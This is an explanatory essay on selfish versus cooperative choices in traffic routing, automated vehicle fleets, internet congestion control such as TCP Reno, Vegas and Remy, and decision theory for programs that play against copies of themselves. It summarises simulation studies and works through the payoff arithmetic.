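The price of anarchy measures how much time drivers lose by choosing their own routes. It is the total travel time when everyone picks their own fastest route, divided by the lowest total a planner could achieve by assigning routes. In Braess's example, the planner would send 500 drivers over the shortcut and 3,500 around it, for an average of 64.7 minutes. Drivers who choose for themselves average 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80 ÷ 64.7, or about 1.24.

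The planner allows a few drivers onto the shortcut because they save more time than other drivers lose. When everyone else is avoiding it, the first driver to take it saves 25 minutes and delays 2,000 others by a hundredth of a minute each, or 20 minutes in total. Later drivers save less time and delay others more. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) calls this kind of delay an externality, a harm that one person's decision imposes on people who had no say in it.

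The economist Arthur Pigou described a simpler case in 1920. In a modern version of it, 1,000 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 1 minute and a narrow road that takes x/1,000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so all the drivers take it, and each trip takes a minute. If 500 drivers took the wide road instead, their trips would still take a minute, but the other 500 trips would take only half a minute. The average would fall to 45 seconds, so the price of anarchy is 60 ÷ 45, or 4/3.

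In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that when the delay on each road rises in a straight line with its traffic, the total travel time of drivers who each pick their own fastest route can reach 4/3 of the lowest possible total but never exceed it, however complicated the network. Delays on real roads rise more steeply as the roads fill up. In a formula planners commonly use, the extra delay grows with the fourth power of the traffic. If the narrow road in Pigou's example behaved like this, the total travel time would be about 2.15 times the lowest possible.

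In 2008, Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong simulated traffic on the road networks of Boston, London and New York to estimate how much time drivers lose when each picks their own fastest route. At the traffic levels where these selfish choices did the most harm, journeys took up to about 30% longer than if a perfect planner had assigned every route. The researchers also identified streets that the cities could close to reduce the predicted travel times. These are model results, and nobody can observe how the same drivers would have fared under such a planner.

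A high price of anarchy doesn't prove the drivers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In Pigou's example, the 500 drivers whom the planner moves to the wide road still take a minute, so they have no reason to want the plan. If the drivers took turns on the narrow road, each would average 45 seconds, so they would all prefer cooperation.

### What navigation apps change

Drivers can take a shortcut only if they know about it. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (2017) models traffic on a freeway and the streets around it. In the model, when no one uses navigation apps, most drivers stay on the freeway even when it is slow. As more drivers use the apps, more leave the freeway for streets that handle heavy traffic badly because of their lights and stop signs.

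In one case study in *POTs* (2018), the navigation app Waze sent more and more rush-hour drivers through a town near a busy highway, crowding its streets. The town briefly closed them to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. *POTs* instead proposes slowing journeys through the town just enough that the app stops recommending the route, while disturbing residents as little as possible.

Traffic that cuts through neighborhoods harms people who aren't in the cars. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists noise, pollution, damaged roads, danger outside schools and jams that block the way to hospitals. Residents aren't players in the drivers' game, so they may be worse off even if the apps save every driver time.

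It is unclear whether navigation apps make traffic worse overall. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) reports simulations that used routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. In light traffic, the apps reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank, vanished or reversed as more drivers did. This suggests that a route can get worse when an app recommends it to many drivers, though emissions are only a rough guide to travel times.

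The blog econlife describes a driver leaving Manhattan who took every turn Waze suggested and met gridlock each time. The blog calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but it looks more like chicken, because each driver wants to be on whichever road the others avoid. If the recommended street was already gridlocked, the driver might have done better to ignore the app, in which case following it wasn't a dominant strategy.

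If everyone gets the same advice at the same moment, traffic can also swing back and forth between routes. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) models drivers whose apps keep moving them to the faster highway. When that highway fills up, the apps send drivers back to the first one, and the cycle can repeat. The paper proposes controlling how quickly drivers react to congestion. Unlike the drivers who avoid Braess's shortcut, these drivers may not have to give anything up, since they weren't gaining much by switching.

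### Cars that learn their own routes

An automated vehicle could learn from experience which route to take. Researchers have tested this in simulations using multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each car tries different routes over many simulated days, gets a score for each journey, and gradually favours the routes that scored well. Because all the cars learn at once, a route that was fast one day may be slow the next.

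Letting every driver pick the fastest route can go wrong even when the drivers' interests don't conflict. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), 22 simulated drivers chose between two roads. Cars on the shorter road had to give way to cars on the longer one where the roads met. The average journey was 53 seconds if everyone took the shorter road and 66 seconds if everyone took the longer one. In both cases, no driver could gain by switching alone, so the game resembled a stag hunt, with one good equilibrium and one bad one.

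The researchers started with everyone on the shorter road and replaced 10 of the human drivers with automated cars. A single automated car easily learned to stay on that road. With 10, five of the seven learning algorithms failed to settle on it, and the humans' average journey rose to between 66 and 72 seconds. The other two did settle on it, but only after long training. When the human drivers could also change roads, even these two ended up close to the bad equilibrium. A company that trained its cars on public roads would impose these delays on everyone while the cars learned.

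The drivers' interests did conflict in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), which simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, each with three possible routes. Once the humans had formed their habits, the researchers replaced 377 of them, about a third, with automated cars. The automated cars learned for 3,000 simulated days while the humans' habits stayed fixed, and then both groups adapted to each other for another 2,000. The researchers repeated the experiment with six different objectives for the automated cars. The table gives the change in average travel time compared with the all-human town, so a minus sign means shorter journeys.

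| Objective of each automated car | Automated cars | Human drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce its own time | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Reduce its own time and the automated cars' average | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
| Reduce its own time and everyone's average | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Reduce its own time and increase the humans' | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
| Reduce everyone's average only | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
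| Increase the humans' time | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

As long as the cars put some weight on their own time, the other objective made almost no difference. The cars saved between 4% and 5%, and the humans lost less than 1%. The results are averages of only three runs, so the small differences between the first four rows could easily be due to chance.

In Csömör, the selfish automated cars saved more time than the human drivers lost, so average travel time fell by about 1%. The human drivers do have a grievance, because the automated cars filled the best routes and pushed some human drivers onto worse ones. But this was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the automated cars gained at the humans' expense, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the defectors lose too.

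The fifth row is surprising because the cars with the most public-spirited objective made traffic 7% slower. Most likely, they failed to learn. When one car changes its route, the average for everyone around it hardly moves, so the car's score is a poor guide to whether the change was good. This problem may get worse in larger road networks. The first results from *URB* (2025), a benchmark for learned routing that includes 29 real road networks, show that current methods scale poorly.

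A company with many automated cars could also choose their routes as a group. In Braess's example, more than 1,000 drivers can shorten their 80-minute journeys by changing routes together, though none of them could do so alone. Human drivers would find this almost impossible to organise. In *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025) argue that cars which communicate could coordinate this way. They found that such cars, on a small invented network, could form exclusive "clubs" by exploiting traffic lights that respond to traffic. The group in Braess's example helps outsiders even more than itself, but these clubs might not help outsiders at all.

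*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that a company trying to attract as many customers as possible to its fleet may do best by continually changing its cars' routes, since it can decide which cars take the congested roads. Travel times could then become unpredictable from day to day.

### Cars that count the delays they cause

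One way to make the learning signal clearer is to tell each car how much delay it caused. After each simulated day, the researchers run the same day again without that car, keeping every other car on the same route. The total time that the others save is the car's marginal cost, m. If e is the car's own travel time, it learns to minimise

e + βm,

where β is the weight on other people's delays. Suppose β is 0.1 and a car can choose between a 10-minute route that delays others by 5 minutes in total, and a 10.2-minute route that delays nobody. The first counts as 10.5 minutes and the second as 10.2, so the car learns to take the second.

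*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this on the two-road network with 22 drivers. It compared automated cars that counted only their own time with ones that also counted delays to the other automated cars, or to everyone. In the runs without random variation in traffic, human journeys averaged between 64 and 70 seconds when the automated cars were selfish, and 51 or 52 seconds when they counted either kind of delay. The automated cars' journeys got shorter too. But the shorter road was already best for everyone in this network, so counting others' delays helped the cars learn faster without requiring any sacrifice.

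The same researchers simulated the real road network of Saint-Arnoult, where the fastest route for one car isn't always the best for the rest. Only 10 of the 111 vehicles were automated. Counting delays to everyone when choosing routes reduced the total travel time by 5 seconds out of about 27,500, which is less than the variation between runs.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, France. When 40% of the vehicles in Ingolstadt were automated and selfish, human journeys became 1.7% longer than before the automated cars arrived. With β = 0.1, they became 1.1% longer. The automated cars' journeys were 3.7% shorter when they were selfish and 3.8% shorter when they weren't, a difference well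 within the variation between runs. So the automated cars reduced the delay to humans by about a third without clearly lengthening their own journeys.

That average hides an incentive to defect. Psarou and colleagues also tried applying the marginal cost to only the 10% of automated cars whose routes most affected traffic. Those cars' journeys became 0.2% longer than before, while the selfish automated cars' journeys became 4.2% shorter. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers picked the cars, because cars that strongly affect traffic may have had less to gain anyway. When they picked 10% at random instead, the cars that counted others' delays saved 3.5% and the selfish ones saved 3.8%. The selfish cars still did better, so a passenger in one of the other cars might reasonably ask to have the setting turned off.

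Giving more weight (β) to other people's travel time didn't always help. Total travel time got worse with β = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and with β = 1 in Provins. This is odd, because a car with β = 1 weighs other people's time the same as its own, so it ranks routes by everyone's total time. The problem is probably in the learning, with hundreds of cars trying to improve the same total at once. The method also takes a lot of computation, with more than 4 million extra simulations for about 414 automated cars and 10,000 days of training.

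The human drivers in Ingolstadt and Provins kept their old habits while the automated cars learned. Real drivers would notice if a road became emptier, and some would move onto it. Yi and Wei (2026) model this mathematically in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*. In their model, humans choose their fastest routes and automated cars choose the routes that minimise total travel time. They proved that the automated cars never increase total travel time if every journey passes through the same points in the same order and drivers choose only between parallel roads. If all routes would take equally long when empty, the automated cars make no difference. On other networks, they can reduce or increase total travel time.

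Altruistic cars help in Braess's example. If all 4,000 drivers are taking the shortcut, the first altruistic car to leave it loses 5 minutes and saves the others about 40 minutes in total. Total travel time keeps falling until 3,500 cars have left.

Yi and Wei found the opposite on a similar network with an additional slow road straight from start to finish. An altruistic car that moves to the slow road takes 18.3 units of time instead of 13.9, which is 4.4 longer. This would save the others 4.9 if nobody else moved, but some human drivers change routes to use the space it left, which reduces the saving to slightly less than 4.4. Total travel time therefore rises as the share of altruistic cars grows from zero to about 5%. By Yi and Wei's formulas the increase is less than 0.1%, so the result matters more in principle than in practice. Yi and Wei also showed that a single controller for all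 the automated cars would reach the same equilibrium under standard assumptions about delays, so central control wouldn't necessarily do better.

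## What happens when courteous and aggressive software share a road or a network?

A company that runs many automated cars can decide how all of them drive, while a driver controls only her own. This can change the result even if the company is just as selfish as the driver. In two field experiments, a single car that drove smoothly calmed the traffic behind it. On computer networks, though, courteous programs can lose out badly to aggressive ones, and engineers have faced this problem since the 1980s.

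### One rule for a whole fleet

In the invented jam with 100 drivers, weaving saves a driver g = 60 seconds and delays each of the others by c = 1 second, so a car that decides for itself weaves. Now suppose one company operates f of the cars, sets one rule for all of them, and cares only about their total travel time. Each of its cars that weaves saves 60 seconds but delays the company's other f − 1 cars by a second each. The company does better by keeping its cars in lane when

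(f − 1)c > g.

Here, that means it needs at least 62 cars. With 61, it makes no difference to the company whether they weave.

If the company's fleet of 62 cars stays in lane, each of its cars gets home one second sooner than if the whole fleet weaves, and each of the other 38 drivers gets home 62 seconds sooner. The company can therefore decide to keep its cars in lane without any concern for other people, even though the other drivers get nearly all of the benefit.

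A company with a smaller fleet still gains by weaving. If it runs 40 of the 100 cars, weaving saves each of its passengers 21 seconds and delays each of the 60 other drivers by 40 seconds. Its passengers save 840 seconds in total, while the other drivers lose 2,400. If a regulator made the company count everyone's time equally, it would stop weaving at any fleet size, because each weaving car saves itself 60 seconds but delays the other 99 cars by a total of 99 seconds.

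Only cars in the same jam count towards the threshold. A robotaxi company could have thousands of cars in a city and still own only a handful of the 100 in any one jam. The threshold is lower if weaving does more harm. If c were 3 seconds, 22 cars would be enough.

The dilemma can return when rival fleets share the road. Suppose two companies each have f cars in the jam, and the other drivers behave the same whatever the companies do. The table shows how many seconds each fleet car saves compared with when both fleets stay in lane.

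| Cars in each fleet | Only its own fleet weaves (T) | Neither weaves (R) | Both weave (P) | Only the rival weaves (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31 | 0 | 1 | −30 | Deadlock |
| 40 | 21 | 0 | −19 | −40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 | 11 | 0 | −39 | −50 | Prisoner's dilemma |

With 50 cars each, a company saves its passengers 11 seconds by weaving, whatever its rival does. If both companies weave, everyone gets home 39 seconds later than if nobody did, the same delay as when 100 separate drivers all weave. With 30 cars each, both companies get their passengers home a second sooner if both weave than if nobody does, so they have no reason to negotiate, but the other 40 drivers lose a minute each.

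### One smooth driver on a ring road

Traffic can jam even if nobody changes lanes. In dense traffic, small differences in speed can grow into stop-and-go waves that travel backwards along the road. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether one car could damp these waves. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres long. They asked the drivers to act as if in rush-hour traffic, to catch up whenever a gap opened, and not to pass. One test car could control its own speed, though a person always steered it.

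In all three runs, a wave appeared within three minutes. The test car then switched to a steady speed close to the traffic's average. It let a gap open when the car in front pulled away, and the gap closed again when that car slowed down. The test car covered the same distance in the same time with less braking, so the cars behind it could brake less too.

In the first run, software held a speed that the researchers chose from outside the car. In the second, a trained human driver held such a speed without automation. In the third, software estimated the right speed from the test car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares all the cars on the track before and during control.

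| Who controlled the test car's speed | Standard deviation of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a speed set from outside | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained human | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Software alone | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

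The human driver's success suggests that the benefit comes from the style of driving and doesn't require automation. But the target speed has to be right. In the first run, the wave nearly vanished when the test car aimed for 7.5 metres per second. When the researchers raised the target to 8, which was faster than the traffic was moving, a wave came back.

These results are a little weaker than they look. The table uses the best stretch of control from each run, and the researchers report only one run of each kind, lasting roughly 7 to 10 minutes. In the first run, the number of cars passing per hour rose further to 2,133 after the researchers switched the controller off, so something else, perhaps practice, may have helped the drivers go faster. The fuel savings are more convincing, at least in the second run, where consumption rose again to 21.6 litres once the human driver stopped smoothing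 the traffic.

The test car's passenger didn't face a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody could overtake. Every car went round the ring at the same average speed, so she saved any time that the others did. On a real highway, drivers in the next lane can move into the gap that a smooth driver leaves. Stern and colleagues warned that large gaps could trigger more lane changes, which could undo some of the smoothing.

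### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, a highway with more than 150,000 vehicles a day and stop-and-go traffic every rush hour. They sent 100 automated vehicles running several control programs into the traffic, and expected them to make up about 1–3% of the vehicles around them. According to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), 276 cameras on tall poles film 4.2 miles of the highway, and software reconstructs each vehicle's path from the video.

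Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report what one of the 100 cars achieved during a morning rush hour. It drove in one of the highway's four lanes and didn't change lanes. Its controller worked out three limits on how fast it could accelerate and always obeyed the lowest:

- The safety limit kept enough distance to stop even if the car in front braked as hard as it could.
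- The target limit steered the car towards the steady speed that the traffic would have without any waves.
- The anticipation limit made the car respond quickly but gently when the car in front changed speed.

The variance in speed was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in the traffic in front, which the car couldn't affect. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres back, and waves began to reappear at about 600 metres.

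Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so halving it reduces the standard deviation by only about 29%, compared with 81% in the best run on the ring road. A measurable effect from one car is still impressive on an open road where other drivers could cut in. But this was one car on one morning, and the traffic in front of it may have differed from the traffic behind it for other reasons.

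Newer results cover more of the cars. The tests suggest energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars, according to brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), which summarises a blog post by researchers at Berkeley. This figure is second-hand, and the saving for the whole highway could be much smaller because the figure covers only traffic near the controlled cars.

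Smoother traffic also isn't necessarily faster. Whether a smooth driver makes a sacrifice depends on whether she gets home later than her neighbours, which we can't tell from energy use or variance in speed. If she loses no time and uses less fuel, driving smoothly is in her own interest, and people may only need to learn how to do it. But if other drivers keep filling the gap in front of her, she may be tempted to close it.

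### How computers share a crowded link

Computers send data over the internet in small packets. When too many packets reach a link at once, a router holds them in a queue, and when the queue is full, it drops new arrivals, which the senders then have to resend. If the senders all keep sending as fast as they can, repeated packets fill the network and very little new data gets through, which engineers call congestion collapse.

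In October 1986, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40, according to Van Jacobson, one of the engineers who worked on the problem.

Jacobson's solution was to change TCP, a standard set of rules for sending data over the internet, so that senders back off. A TCP sender has a limit, called its window, on how many packets it can have in transit at once. In a version called Reno, the sender adds about one packet to its window for each round trip, the time it takes for a packet to arrive and its receipt to come back. When the sender detects a lost packet, it halves the window.

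Suppose a link can handle 100 packets per round trip, and two senders have windows of 20 and 60. Both windows grow by 10, to 30 and 70, when the link overflows and both senders halve them to 15 and 35. The windows then grow to 40 and 60 before the next cut, and to 45 and 55 before the one after. Each cut halves the difference, so the two senders approach equal shares without communicating with each other. *TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013) notes that the proof of this result assumes long connections and senders that all detect congestion at the same moment.

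A user who ignored the rule could get more than her share, as long as most others obeyed it. In the discussion under *Superrationality and network flow control*, one commenter points out that almost nobody ignores it, and another says that most users never rewrite the part of their system that controls sending. The people who write that software choose for many computers at once, so they are in a similar position to the company with 62 cars. If they shipped a version that never backed off, their own users would compete with one another.

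### Why the more polite sender loses

A Reno sender slows down only after it has lost a packet, by which time the queue is already full. An alternative called Vegas slows down earlier, when packets start to take longer. It records the round-trip time on an empty network and uses it to calculate how fast it should be sending. With a window of 20 packets and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the expected rate is 200 packets a second. If the round trip lengthens to 125 milliseconds, the actual rate falls to 160. Vegas reduces its window when the shortfall passes a set threshold and increases it when the shortfall is very small.

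If all senders use Vegas, queues stay short. Winstein and Balakrishnan simulated eight senders on one link, and their results imply that an all-Vegas network had about 45% less queueing delay than an all-Reno one. It also carried about 16% less data per sender.

When the two share a link, Vegas can get much less of it than Reno. The router forwards packets in the order they arrive, so each sender's share of the link is roughly its share of the queue. Suppose the queue holds 50 packets. The Vegas sender is designed to keep only a few there, say 3, and the Reno sender has the other 47. Vegas then gets 6% of the link and Reno gets 94%. If Vegas backs off further, Reno fills the space. Vegas's packets also have to wait in the long queue that Reno created, so Vegas loses the short delays it backs off early to achieve.

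Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the users want. A user who cares mostly about her share of the link does better with Reno, whichever version the other user runs. If both users are on video calls, they may still prefer that both use Vegas, because short delays matter more to them than the extra data Reno would carry, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If both are downloading large files, they may prefer that both use Reno, which makes the game a deadlock.

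The ring road had no such problem, because the researchers told the drivers not to pass. The gap in front of the test car stayed empty until the test car used it. On a network, nothing stops a Reno sender from taking whatever Vegas gives up. A multi-lane highway probably falls in between, since other drivers can take the gap but have to change lanes to do it.

Yielding easily can even be useful. Another commenter on *Superrationality and network flow control* notes that most BitTorrent programs, which people use to share large files, deliberately slow down before ordinary TCP does. They give way to a web browser on the same connection, but can use most of the connection's capacity when nothing else needs it. The delay matters little to someone who leaves a download running overnight.

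### A rule designed for every sender at once

Winstein and Balakrishnan wanted a computer to design the rule for sending packets, so they had to choose the rule's goal. In ordinary game theory, you test a choice by holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. With others' behaviour fixed, a sender that wants more throughput (data delivered per second) on a network like the internet always gains by sending another packet. If every sender reasons this way, the equilibrium is congestion collapse.

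Even milder selfishness can cause waste. Winstein and Balakrishnan describe earlier research by Akella and colleagues in which every player had to use the same version of TCP but could choose how quickly to speed up and how sharply to slow down. The equilibrium was usually inefficient. The exception was Reno with simple queues that drop packets only when full, where it was efficient but unfair.

Winstein and Balakrishnan instead assumed that every sender would run the same rule, and looked for the one that would then work best. They called this superrationality, after Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should choose the move that is best if all of them make it.

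Their program, Remy, scores a rule by adding up the results for all senders. In one version, each sender's score is

log(throughput) − w × log(delay),

where w is the importance of short delays. The logarithm makes it costly to starve anyone. Ignoring delay, the total score for two senders is highest when the product of their shares is highest. Equal shares give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the split between Reno and Vegas in the example above gives 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.06.

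Remy builds a table that matches what a sender observes to what it should do. The sender tracks the average time between receipts, the average time between the packets it sent, and how much longer the latest round trip was than the shortest one. It responds by changing its window and the minimum time between packets. Remy starts with one response for every situation and improves it as follows:

1. It simulates the current table on at least 16 randomly generated networks and finds the entry that senders use most.
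2. It tries about 100 changes to that entry, giving each change to all the senders at once.
3. It keeps the best change if the total score improves, and repeats until nothing helps.
4. After several rounds, it splits the busiest entry into eight, so that senders can respond to finer differences.

The second step makes the method superrational. If Remy gave a change to only one sender, it would reward tricks that took capacity from the rest. When every sender gets the change, such a trick hurts them all and lowers the total score. For the same reason, the 100 drivers would stop weaving if they had to choose one rule for everybody.

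The finished tables had between 162 and 204 entries. When eight senders on a simulated link used one of these tables, they delivered 1.7 times as much data as with Cubic, a widely used version of TCP, and had 3.4 times less queueing delay. They delivered 3.1 times as much data as with Vegas, with slightly less delay. So the all-Vegas network was better than some alternatives, but it wasn't the best form of cooperation available.

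These results come from simulations and depend on the real network resembling the ones Remy trained on. On a simulated mobile network, whose speed varied more than Remy's design allowed for, the advantage over Cubic shrank to 1.2 times as much data and 1.7 times less delay. A table designed for a single link speed did very well at that speed, but its performance dropped quickly at higher or lower speeds. Winstein and Balakrishnan say they don't clearly understand why the tables work.

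A bigger assumption is that every sender runs the same rule. To test what happens when they don't, Winstein and Balakrishnan put one Remy sender on a link with one sender that used either Cubic or Compound, another version of TCP. They designed this Remy table to tolerate the long queues that Cubic and Compound create.

| Rival and type of traffic | Remy (megabits per second) | Rival (megabits per second) |
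|---|---|---|
| Compound, average pause of 200 milliseconds | 2.12 | 1.79 |
| Compound, average pause of 100 milliseconds | 2.18 | 2.75 |
| Compound, average pause of 10 milliseconds | 2.28 | 3.90 |
| Cubic, average transfer of 100 kilobytes | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| Cubic, average transfer of 1 megabyte | 2.09 | 1.28 |

Remy did much better than Vegas would be expected to do against Reno. It beat Cubic in both tests, and it beat Compound when the pauses were longest, because it was quicker to use capacity the other sender left free. When the pauses were shorter, Compound got up to 1.7 times as much capacity as Remy. A rule that is best when everyone uses it can still lose to a different rule, so its designer has to plan for senders that use other rules as well as those that use the same one.

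Whether superrationality is the right word is debatable. A commenter on *Superrationality and network flow control* argued that the machines only execute their programs, so this is an ordinary optimisation problem and not a game. The reply was that optimising a single sender's throughput produces a rule that breaks the network, so the designer still needs a reason to optimise for all the senders together. Both points seem right to me. A designer who controls every sender doesn't need game theory, but she is back in a game as soon as somebody else designs a competing rule.

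### Could makers of driving software agree to cooperate?

Companies that write driving software could try to agree on a rule directly. The 2020 blog post *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code* points out that all the "drivers" of self-driving cars can meet in one room, negotiate rules of the road, and then have their cars follow those rules exactly. It also suggests that cars could play tit for tat by yielding to cars that yield to others. Tit for tat is a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

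Cooperation should be much easier for two companies than for 100 strangers. Two companies with 50 cars each in the same jam would meet again every rush hour, and their cars could record who weaved. By the formula for repeated games, (T − R)/(T − P), cooperation can be an equilibrium if each company gives the next rush hour at least 11/50, or 22%, of the weight it gives this one. Most companies presumably give it more than that.

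But retaliation could hurt bystanders. If the companies had 40 cars each and one punished the other by weaving for one rush hour, it would also delay each of the 20 remaining drivers by 40 seconds. Tit for tat is even harder when individual cars have to trust strangers to return the favour. Ezzat Elokda, a researcher at ETH Zurich, commented on the post that this is far more complex than the textbook two-player game. His group was instead studying a "karma" system, which would reward drivers for yielding without using money.

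The companies would also have to agree on what counts as defecting. Commenters on the post disagree about the "Pittsburgh left", in which the first driver waiting to turn left goes as soon as the light turns green, before the oncoming traffic. One side says this delays the whole intersection. The other says it helps everyone stuck behind the turning car when there is no turning lane, and that a move can be both selfish and cooperative.

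Even if a company prefers courteous driving, its customers may not. Suppose a company has 62 of the 100 cars and keeps them in lane while the other 38 drivers weave. Its passengers get home 38 seconds late, and the weavers get home 23 seconds early. If the company then lets passengers choose a pushier setting, each one who chooses it saves 60 seconds and delays each of the other 99 cars by a second. Once all 62 have chosen it, they get home 39 seconds late, one second later than before, and the other 38 drivers lose 62 seconds each. A company that refuses to offer the setting may still lose customers to one that does, because the first passenger to switch would save a minute.

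## Should a program cooperate with a copy of itself?

A company with 62 cars in a jam can make all of them stay in lane. If each car's software decides for itself and serves only its own passenger, nobody can impose such a rule. But cars with the same software tend to make the same choices, so if one program decides to weave, its copies probably will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this correlation gives the program a reason to stay in lane.

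Suppose Ann and Ben are now exact copies of one program and play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Nothing in the program is random, so the same inputs always produce the same output. The copies run in separate rooms, receive identical inputs and can't communicate. Each knows all this and cares only about its own payoff.

The copies are bound to make the same move, so each will get either 3 or 1, but defecting is still the dominant move.

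### What the decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory, Ann chooses the act with the best effects, taking Ben's choice as fixed. Let q be the probability she gives to Ben cooperating. She expects 3q if she cooperates and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, if she defects. Defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is, so she defects. Ben reasons the same way, so each gets 1.

Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news. She cooperates, because learning that she had cooperated would mean that Ben had too and that she was getting 3, while learning that she had defected would mean that she was getting 1.

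According to Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), evidential and causal decision theory both recommend the act with the best range of likely outcomes, but causal decision theory holds fixed everything outside the agent's control. Ben's choice is outside Ann's control in the ordinary sense, so if Ann follows causal decision theory, she disregards the evidence her own choice gives her about his.

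Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third approach, in which Ann should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. They give the example of two working calculators, which both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 although neither causes the other's answer. Ann and Ben also run the same procedure, so if hers were to output "defect", his would too. She therefore compares a payoff of 3 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, and cooperates.

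Functional and evidential decision theory agree about copies, but they disagree in some other cases where an act is good news. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer knows whether the rumour is true and can predict what she will do. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. She gets the letter. Paying would be good news, because it would mean that she has no termites, so under evidential decision theory she should pay.

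But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. A homeowner who always refuses gets the letter only when her house is infested, while one who always pays gets it only when her house is fine and loses $1,000 for nothing. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because the infestation doesn't depend on a copy of her decision procedure or a prediction of its output.

| Theory | What it asks | Against a copy | The termite letter |
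|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Which act has the best effects? | Defect | Refuse |
| Evidential | Which act would be the best news? | Cooperate | Pay |
| Functional | Which output of my decision procedure is best? | Cooperate | Refuse |

Soares and Levinstein think cases like this letter refute evidential decision theory. The theory still has defenders, and Isaacs and Levinstein write that it is "far from clear" that the evidential policy is irrational when one describes the two theories by what each holds fixed.

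Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma in 1983, with the idea of superrationality that Winstein and Balakrishnan later borrowed for computer networks. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) quotes his argument that if reasoning dictates an answer, every ideal reasoner should reach it independently, as with a sum in arithmetic. Rational players therefore either all cooperate or all defect. This means Ann and Ben can ignore every outcome off the diagonal of the payoff table, and the best one left gives them 3 each.

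Hofstadter's rule works only in symmetric games, where the players have the same options and payoffs. It would keep all 100 drivers in lane if weaving harmed them equally, but it gives no answer if drivers at the front lose less than those at the back. Fourny extends the rule to asymmetric games, as long as no player is indifferent between two outcomes. His method gives at most one solution, and none for some games.

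Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality, according to the online forum LessWrong. He coined the word to avoid arguing with economists about what "rational" means. Yudkowsky had the same intuition but tried to reclaim the word "rational" for it.

### How similar do the players need to be?

Real players are rarely exact copies. Suppose Ben's choice matches Ann's with probability p, whichever move she makes. If she cooperates, she gets R when he matches her and S when he doesn't. If she defects, she gets P when he matches her and T when he doesn't. By evidential decision theory, she should cooperate when

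pR + (1 − p)S > pP + (1 − p)T.

Collecting the terms gives p(R − P) > (1 − p)(T − S), and so

p > (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 71%. When p is 0.8, she expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. When p is 0.6, she expects 1.8 and 2.6. Similar players can therefore have good reason to defect against each other, even if both accept evidential decision theory.

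The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the copy case, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The formula gives a threshold of 1,001,000/2,000,000, or 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss.

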